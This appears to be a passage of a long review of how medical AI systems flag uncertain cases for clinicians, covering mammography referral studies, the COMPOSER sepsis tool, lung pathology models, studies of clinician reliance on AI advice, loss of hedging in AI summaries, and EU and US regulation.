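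Verboom notes that under the confidence rule, the model alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. In a passage that AJMC quotes, her team suggests letting the model decide alone only when it is certain that the risk is low. The model's own recalls make up about 4.5 per 1,000 exams, so having radiologists read these too would raise the reading load only slightly, from 61.9% to roughly 62.4%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would still double-read their exams more often. Verboom also told AJMC that the numbers probably won't apply directly to other countries, such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

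### Decision referral in Germany

An earlier simulation, reported in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), used the same idea without a separate uncertainty estimate. Christian Leibig led the 2017 retinopathy study described earlier and later joined Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software. The simulation set two thresholds on a model's cancer score. The software treats exams below the lower threshold as normal, leaves those between the two to the radiologist, and treats those above the upper one as suspicious whatever the radiologist thinks. The researchers call this approach decision referral.

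They set the thresholds on validation data, then applied them to 82,851 exams from two screening sites whose data had not been used to train the model. The table compares several settings with a single radiologist. The last column shows the share of all exams that the software correctly cleared as normal.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
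| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set for less work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist when it decided every case, but when it decided only the clear cases and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together did better than either alone. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the combination at its main setting would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist and raise about 100 fewer false alarms.

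All the cancers in the data had been found by screening, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The researchers could therefore test whether the software catches cancers that one reader misses and the other finds, but not whether it catches cancers that both miss. They also assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every confident result, right or wrong. Vara funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

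Both mammography studies report that the model performs much better on the cases it is confident about. Some of that improvement is automatic, because most of the ranking mistakes that lower an AUROC involve scores near the middle, which the referral rule removes. For referral, the model needs to match the clinician on the same confident cases. Leibig and colleagues reported that it surpassed the radiologists on the confident cases among their German exams.

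### Thresholds fixed in advance in lung pathology

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) set their uncertainty thresholds using only the training slides. They point out that several earlier pathology studies had chosen theirs after looking at the test cases.

The model distinguishes two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in images of tissue. It divides each slide into small tiles and estimates the uncertainty of each tile with 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. It then discards uncertain tiles, averages the uncertainty of the rest, and marks the slide as low-confidence if the average is above a threshold.

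The ordinary model was right for 85.3% of patients from a second national collection. The model with thresholds was right for 97.5% of the patients for whom it gave a high-confidence answer. The corresponding figures for 190 tumours from the Mayo Clinic were 94.1% and 100%. The share of patients who got a high-confidence answer varied with the number of training slides, from 66% to 100% in the first collection and from 71% to 95% at Mayo.

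Dolezal and colleagues also gave the model cancers from other organs, which it had never seen in training.

| Cancer from outside the lung | Slides | Right without a threshold | Answered with high confidence | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 700 | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| Neither type | 4,015 | None | 21.5% | None |

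The method worked best in the second row, where the flag removed most of the errors on unfamiliar tissue. In the bottom row, neither of the model's two possible answers could be right, but it still gave one with high confidence on 862 slides. A pathologist would not normally use a lung model on such a tumour, but if a slide were mislabelled, the flag would miss the problem about one time in five.

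The thresholds also stopped helping when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. The high-confidence predictions were then no better than an ordinary model's. Screening programmes look for even rarer conditions, so results from balanced data may not hold there.

### What stored records can't show

The mammography simulations, like the CoDoC tests, assume that clinicians would read the referred cases just as they had before. Stored records also lack some outcomes. When radiologists sent home a woman whom the software would have recalled, she had no biopsy to show whether the software was right.

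Some studies address part of this by asking clinicians to read stored cases with the software. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four junior radiologists in Iran read 300 exams each. In one arrangement, the AI made the final decision whenever the radiologist was unsure. In another, the more severe of the two opinions counted, and the readers' AUROC for disease rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The first arrangement reverses the usual direction of referral. It depends on the doctor's uncertainty rather than the model's, so it can't show whether a model's flag works. One exam in five showed cancer, far more than in real screening, which can change how people read.

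### COMPOSER and its indeterminate cases

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, is further into clinical use than any other system discussed here that has an explicit uncertainty method. It estimates sepsis risk from laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and other records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it determines when to withhold a prediction.

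The program stores two collections of examples from its development data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It uses a conformal test to compare each new patient's data with both. If the data are not similar enough to either collection, the program marks the case as "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise it calculates a risk score. Here conformal prediction checks whether a patient's data resemble the development data, whereas in the earlier section it produced a set of diagnoses. A case can fail this check because the patient is unusual or because the record has a typing error or many missing tests.

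The 2021 study was retrospective and covered 515,720 patients at two medical centres. In emergency departments, the program marked 14% to 16% of time windows as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% for patients with it. In intensive care, the shares were about 25% to 28% without sepsis and 12% to 14% with it. Typically, 1.1% of septic patients had every relevant window marked indeterminate, so the check rarely blocked all predictions for a septic patient.

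At the second hospital, COMPOSER raised 86% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a simple neural network with the same inputs, and 78% fewer in the emergency department. Shashikumar and colleagues credit this to the indeterminate label. But COMPOSER also handled missing data and represented the patient differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the conformal check. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care. If both systems caught the same proportion of septic patients, an 86% fall in false alarms should have raised that share far more. The two figures are probably based on different ways of counting alarms, so it is unclear how many fewer alarms a ward would have had.

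The researchers admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a nurse might, for example, be prompted to order more tests. Unless such a step is added, COMPOSER abstains without escalating the case, so the patient gets the usual care and no one learns that the software couldn't classify the case.

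Before COMPOSER went live, the San Diego team ran it silently. Gabriel Wardi, one of its developers, says in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* that it ran in real time for nine months while doctors and nurses saw none of its results. Physicians on the project reviewed cases where it did well or badly and adjusted it. A silent run exposes problems that may not appear in stored data, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the prediction needs it, but it can't show whether a nurse will act on an alert.

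### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER began running in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a patient's risk score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it and could message a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

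| Septic patients | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended early treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The middle column shows forecasts from a statistical model based on earlier trends, the season, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths.

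More than half of the 1.9-point fall in deaths comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The observed fall between the two periods was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance with these numbers of patients. The forecast may be right, because sepsis deaths tend to rise in winter and the period after the launch ran from December to April. But the seasonal pattern came from less than two years of data, all from the pandemic. The model did adjust for COVID-19 infection. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients.

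The number of alerts raises another doubt. Nurses received about 235 a month, or some 1,100 over the whole period. In the earlier tests, about 20% of emergency-department alarms were correct. If that held, about 225 alerts concerned patients with sepsis. Only about one in ten septic patients was expected to die, so saving 22 more lives would have meant preventing nearly all the expected deaths in this group. Either the alerts were correct more often in live use, or they reached unusually sick patients, or something else also lowered the death rate. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

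There is some evidence that the alerts changed care. Nurses answered more than half of them by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. For one typical patient, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably called doctors about the patients who looked sickest, and those patients would have got antibiotics faster anyway. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

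These results don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty step, because every patient after the launch had a version of COMPOSER that included it. The step could have helped a lot if it removed most false alarms, since nurses would have had more reason to believe the alerts they did see, and a version with more false alarms might have failed. It could also have had no effect, with the whole benefit coming from the risk score, the training sessions and the message button. It could even have been slightly harmful, if some indeterminate patients had sepsis that an alert would have caught.

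### Sending uncertain sepsis cases to a language model

A later version of COMPOSER comes closer to testing an uncertainty rule in isolation. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, which the program calls only when the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Scores of 0.75 and above trigger an alert directly. Much as in MoBayes, the language model picks out symptoms from the patient's notes, and a separate calculator ranks sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The program then sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

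The team ran the system in the same two emergency departments and measured its accuracy on 754 visits in May and June 2024.

| Live data, 2024 | COMPOSER alone | With the language model for uncertain scores |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

If correct alerts are counted per patient, both versions detected about 98 of the 139 septic patients, and the number of patients with false alarms fell from roughly 290 to 70. Two clinicians on the team reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert, so some of those alerts may have been useful.

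Unlike the mammography studies, the comparison keeps the same risk model and changes what happens to its uncertain cases. But it shows the value of a second opinion more than the value of choosing cases by uncertainty, because the researchers didn't send an equal number of other cases to the language model. The alert threshold also changed, from 0.6 for COMPOSER alone to the band. The notes may also contain a doctor's own suspicion of infection, in which case the software would partly repeat what the staff already thought. The reported results measure accuracy, not whether patients did better.

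### Decision referral in live screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report a much larger live test of Vara's software in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It used the two-threshold approach from the German simulation, but radiologists still read every exam. The software tagged exams below the lower threshold "normal". If a radiologist judged an exam normal but its score was above the upper threshold, the software displayed a warning that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It gave no advice on exams in between.

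The comparison was concurrent, which avoids the main weakness of the San Diego study, but it wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software. Adjusted for who read the exam and what the software predicted, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

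The adjustment again makes a large difference. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and unadjusted recalls were higher with the software, at 44.5 against 38.4. Correction was necessary because radiologists had used the software more often on exams that it tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment, but all of them depend on having measured whatever influenced the radiologists' decisions to use the software.

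PRAIM also reports counts for the exams on which the software was confident. In the group that used the software, radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings about exams they had first judged normal, and 204 of those women had cancer. The second radiologist who read each exam would have found some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams the software tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

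That calculation includes only the cancers radiologists found despite the tag. When they could see the tags, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams, compared with 0.23 per 1,000 (25 in 107,164) among exams they read without the software that it would have tagged. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of exams may explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise because a "normal" tag makes radiologists look less carefully, in which case the tagged exams contained more than 20 cancers. Radiologists did spend less time on tagged exams, an average of 39 seconds against 67 for the rest.

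### Randomised trials and routing by risk

Breast screening also has the strongest evidence from a randomised trial. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI software, and its first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

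Later analyses were more favourable. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase, with 44% less reading for radiologists. The software group also had 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial was designed to test whether the new method was meaningfully worse, and this result showed that it was not, but did not show that it was better. The panel also reports higher sensitivity with the software and specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

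MASAI routed exams by the model's estimate of cancer risk, not by its uncertainty. The software rated each exam's risk from 1 to 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The table compares how the designs treat the same exam.

| Model's result | MASAI | Dutch simulation | PRAIM |
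|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the exam is normal | One radiologist | No radiologist | Two radiologists, with a "normal" tag for those using the software |
| Uncertain, with a middling score | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, with no advice |
| Confident that the exam shows cancer | Two radiologists | No radiologist, immediate recall | Two radiologists, with a warning if one using the software sees nothing |

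Under the Dutch rule, radiologists give most of their attention to the uncertain exams, while in MASAI they give it to the most suspicious. A good result for MASAI is therefore evidence that one radiologist can safely read lower-risk exams with software support. It doesn't show that software can decide alone when it is confident, because every woman in the trial had at least one human reader. The software also gave radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, so part of the extra detection may have come from that support rather than from routing.

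An uncertainty flag might help with cancers that risk routing sends to only one reader. In the retrospective comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. A flag could send those exams to a second reader if the model was uncertain about them, but it wouldn't help if the model was confidently wrong or the cancer wasn't yet visible. Researchers could check how often the model was uncertain by running it on stored screening images from patients later diagnosed with interval cancers.

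Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, also escalated exams by risk. It used software as an independent third reader, and an exam with a high enough risk score went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it.

None of these trials or live studies compares the same model with and without a flag for uncertain cases while keeping the amount of review the same. The San Diego language-model study comes closest, but it reports only accuracy.

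### How to test the flag by itself

A trial could isolate the effect of flagging uncertain cases by giving two groups the same model, disease thresholds and staff training. One group's uncertain cases would be flagged and sent to a clinician, while the other group would receive the model's answers without flags. The trial would also need a third group, in which clinicians review as many cases as in the flagged group but the software selects them by risk or at random. Without this group, the trial could not show whether uncertainty is a better way to choose cases.

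Every patient in the trial needs the same follow-up, including those whose answers the system did not flag. Otherwise, researchers will find errors mainly in the flagged cases, where clinicians looked for them, and will overestimate the share of all errors that the system flags.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. If sepsis mortality is 11.4% without COMPOSER and 9.5% with it, as in the San Diego estimate, a trial would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the conformal check accounts for one percentage point of that improvement, a trial would need about 14,000 in each group to isolate its effect. The two San Diego departments would take nearly ten years to see that many patients. Interval cancers are rarer still, at 1.7 per 1,000 women in Norway. At that rate, confirming a 12% reduction would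 take around 600,000 women in each group, more than took part in all of PRAIM.

A trial could be smaller if it randomized only the cases that the flag affects, because the two versions of a system handle all other cases identically. COMPOSER, for example, could calculate a risk score even for indeterminate patients. When the score was high enough for an alert but the conformal check would have blocked it, the software could randomly show the alert to the nurse or withhold it. The researchers could then measure how many of these patients had sepsis, how soon they got antibiotics and how many received antibiotics they didn't need. A diagnostic program could similarly give either a flagged referral or an ordinary answer at random in each uncertain case, provided that a clinician still made the final decision in both groups.

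This design would miss any effect on the other patients. If fewer false alarms make nurses respond faster to the remaining alerts, the benefit goes to people whose cases were never uncertain. To measure that benefit, a trial would have to switch whole departments between the two versions in random order, perhaps every few months, and record how staff respond to every alert. Such a trial could measure response times and unnecessary treatments, even where deaths are too rare to measure.

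## What clinicians do with flagged cases

A flag prevents harm only if the clinician who reviews the case corrects the answer. Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

If reviewers correct 70% of the wrong answers they see, they fix 56 errors. Of the 44 that remain, 24 are in cases a reviewer looked at and 20 are in cases nobody reviewed. The department does between four and five reviews for each error it fixes.

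Better reviewing would help about as much as a better flag. Reviewers would fix eight more errors if they corrected 80% of those they saw, and seven more if the flag caught 90% of all errors. Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, which is why the cost rule described earlier includes both their sensitivity and their specificity. Changing 5% of the 180 right answers would add nine errors, raising the number that remain from 44 to 53.

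The 70% figure is an assumption, and few studies measure it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after seeing a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses and rejected it in the other 18 (60%). An expert who rejects a wrong prediction may still choose another wrong answer, so the share of errors corrected could be lower. The sample is tiny, and some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so they would not have been flagged.

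### Ways of showing uncertainty

One of the more detailed comparisons of ways to show uncertainty tested members of the public, not clinicians. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read facts about 40 people, such as their age, education and type of job, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants learned after every answer whether it was right. One group worked alone, while the other four saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time.

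| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. An overall accuracy figure, like the constant confidence score in the first section, can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. The comparison is not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the group without AI separately.

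Confidence scores and similar-case accuracy both helped participants reject the AI's wrong predictions when reported reliability was low, but made them more likely to follow wrong predictions when it was high. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI was wrong eight times, four times with low reported reliability and four times with high. When reported reliability was low, the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction were 39% lower with a confidence score, and 45% lower with similar-case accuracy, than with the prediction alone. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with a confidence score and 1.9 times as high with similar-case accuracy as with the prediction alone.

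*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), written with Behzad and other members of the team, applies these results to physicians. It describes similar-case accuracy as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original data don't support this. In those cases, people shown similar-case accuracy followed the AI more often than people shown only its prediction. They followed it less often than people shown a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

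The studies of clinicians are smaller, and their results are mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores. But in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which had 28 healthcare professionals make decisions about breast cancer, high confidence scores made participants rely too much on the AI and reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it. These findings are compatible if clinicians follow the AI more when its confidence score is high and less when the score is low. In that case, the scores help only if they are good at separating the AI's correct answers from its errors.

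There is less evidence on intervals, such as "30% to 50%" instead of "40%". *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 paper by Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that people decide better with an estimate and an interval than with an estimate alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, cite the same paper for the finding that people may misread uncertainty estimates. They suggest that people without statistical training may find categories, such as whether the AI deferred, easier to interpret. The language-model agent in the Aachen X-ray study also handled a binary flag better than raw numbers, but a result from a language model is weak evidence about doctors.

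*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedged wording made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, without making their decisions more accurate. It also cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of the AI depended more on the accuracy they observed than on its stated confidence. Participants in Behzad and colleagues' study could observe accuracy because they learned the correct answer within seconds, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, or never find out.

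### Trusting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Physicians may keep trusting a wrong AI even when they get immediate feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would stop trusting an AI when their own patients' results contradicted it. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. They were told that an AI had classed each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

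| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
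| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label. In the second, they concluded that an ineffective drug worked, and that it worked better for one group.

The physicians' treatment choices explain part of the first result. They followed the AI's labels and treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% against 48%, which made the labels look right. That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated and the ratings still differed by 20 points. Many physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug added. That would explain a rating near 70 for an ineffective drug, but not the gap between the groups.

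Because the disease was invented, physicians had only the AI's labels and the recoveries to go on, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI could be sensible in that position. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from another source, so they don't show that physicians trust an AI more than they would trust a colleague or a laboratory. The AI gave no confidence level or flag. Still, the results suggest that reviewers won't reliably discover a model's weaknesses from their own cases. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians' susceptibility to advice, proposes training them on test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses.

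Clinicians also reject correct advice. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*). Of the decisions they changed after seeing the AI's indication, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was right, and experienced examiners made this error more often. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a small experiment, whose statistics imply about 27 participants. Participants scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI described as about 76% accurate. Explanations made them more confident but did not improve their score, which was 48.8%.

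Clinicians too can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists who used an AI assistant became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. A hospital therefore can't judge its reviews by asking reviewers how sure they feel. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues recommend measuring how often advice leads clinicians to change a decision for the worse and how long they spend checking it.

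### Whether reviewers should see the AI's answer

A system that escalates a case can show the reviewer its provisional answer or withhold it. Bondi and colleagues tested this choice with 198 members of the public, who judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know this. They saw one of four messages with each photograph. The table shows their accuracy. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages.

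| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that the AI deferred | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, but less accurate when shown its answer. Without the deferral message, seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The loss was larger because people and the AI tend to find the same photographs hard. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its answer could improve their accuracy less.

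The researchers chose these photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. At the same rates, showing the AI's answer would raise accuracy if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the cases under review. In the example at the start of this section, 180 of the 260 flagged answers (69%) are right, so showing them might help slightly. If a better flag sent clinicians the same 80 errors but only 80 right answers, showing the answers would lower accuracy. The case for hiding the answer therefore gets stronger as the flag picks out errors more precisely. Bondi and colleagues warn that their findings probably won't hold for every task or level of expertise, so a hospital should treat the 63% as an illustration.

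A randomised trial supports showing physicians the AI's answer, but its cases had not been flagged. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others answered alone before seeing it and could then revise their answers.

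| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall scores of the two AI groups did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the other AI group. This fits the wildlife result, since GPT-4 was better than the physicians on these cases and following it usually helped. Following the AI is least likely to help on flagged cases.

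Among the physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The order also affected the AI's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers and 3% when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the AI before giving it the physician's answers.

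A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their own diagnosis before the system reveals its answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people reading X-rays of joints first gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating. They then saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer before giving a final diagnosis. A hospital that used this procedure could count how many errors the AI's answers corrected and how many they introduced. The procedure would also suit many doctors. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of the physicians preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question that assessment.

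### Unflagged cases and false flags

In the wildlife study, the deferral message raised people's accuracy on the same photographs by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues didn't measure viewing time, but they suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. If so, clinicians may also look less carefully at unflagged cases, as the radiologists in the German PRAIM study may have done with exams tagged "normal".

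Clinicians can cancel the benefit of flags if they check unflagged cases less carefully. Suppose they read all 1,000 cases in the example and, without flags, correct half of the 100 errors. With flags, they correct 60% of the 80 flagged errors but only 10% of the 20 unflagged ones, for the same total of 50. A hospital can check for this by mixing some unflagged cases into the review queue without telling reviewers which they are. A random 5% of the 740 unflagged cases would be 37 cases containing one error on average, so the hospital would need many weeks of cases to get a useful estimate.

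False flags become a larger share of all flags as a model improves. In the example, 69% of flagged answers are right. If a better model made only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and its flag still caught 80% of errors and left 80% of right answers unflagged, it would flag 16 errors and 196 right answers, or about 12 right answers for every wrong one. A reviewer might then start to approve flagged answers by habit, but none of these studies followed clinicians long enough to measure this. The closest evidence is the research on hedged wording, where warnings changed how much people accepted but did not help them pick out the errors.

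Reviews also take time. Barone and colleagues describe a trial with 92 physicians in which help from GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. At that rate, 260 reviews would take almost nine extra hours. Senoglu and colleagues argue that when a clinician makes every decision, a system should show only high-confidence suggestions, because the clinician has to verify each one. Hiding a weak suggestion is safe in that setting because the clinician still sees the case.

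### How uncertainty disappears from the record

Uncertainty can also get lost after a flagged case is reviewed. Suppose a radiologist reviews a flagged X-ray and writes "possible pneumonia", and a language model then summarises the notes for the next shift as "pneumonia". The next doctor may start treatment without knowing that anyone had doubts.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and used a rule-based program to find 9,184 statements containing a phrase that indicates how certain a finding is, such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible" or "unclear". Three language models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. The table shows how often a model kept the original level of certainty when it mentioned the finding. The second figure in each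 cell is the result with a prompt that told the model to preserve uncertain statements and add no interpretations.

| Model | Summary for a clinician | Version for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% → 63% | 34% → 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% → 63% | 39% → 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% → 56% | 38% → 48% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models turned 38% to 45% of the findings they kept into definite statements. They made a finding sound less certain only about 2% of the time. They also left out roughly half or more of the findings. As a result, 11% to 24% of the original statements appeared in the summaries with their level of certainty intact. Summaries have to leave some things out, so not every omission is a mistake.

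The models could often recognise uncertainty when asked about it directly. Gemini assigned the right level of certainty to 78% of single statements and did worst on those at the "possible" level. Du and colleagues suggest that models drop hedges because they favour short, fluent text over exact levels of certainty.

The two-in-five figure for false certainty calls for some caution. Over a third of the statements were plain negations, such as "no fracture", so the benchmark measures more than the loss of doubt. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that the program had correctly extracted only 82% of the statements in a sample. The three models are small or no longer current, and larger ones may do better. But even in the best result with the stricter prompt, the model failed to preserve the original level of certainty in 37% of the findings it kept.

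A safer design is for the hospital's software to store the diagnosis, its probability and the reviewer's decision in fields separate from the text, and to copy them unchanged into every summary. A language model can then write the rest of the summary but cannot change "possible" to "definite" in those fields.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk. Its article on human oversight requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its answers. Developers must also tell hospitals how accurate the system is and what conditions could make it less accurate, and hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Vinas and colleagues describe the Act as expecting people to validate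 or reject AI outputs, but the oversight article requires only that they be able to do so, not that they check every answer.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Software that EU law already regulates as a medical device should fall under the later date.

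In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside medical-device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Another is that it doesn't analyse medical images, so the X-ray and mammography systems in this report would not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision-support software recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and methods a recommendation is based on, how they validated it, and its known limitations, including missing patient information.

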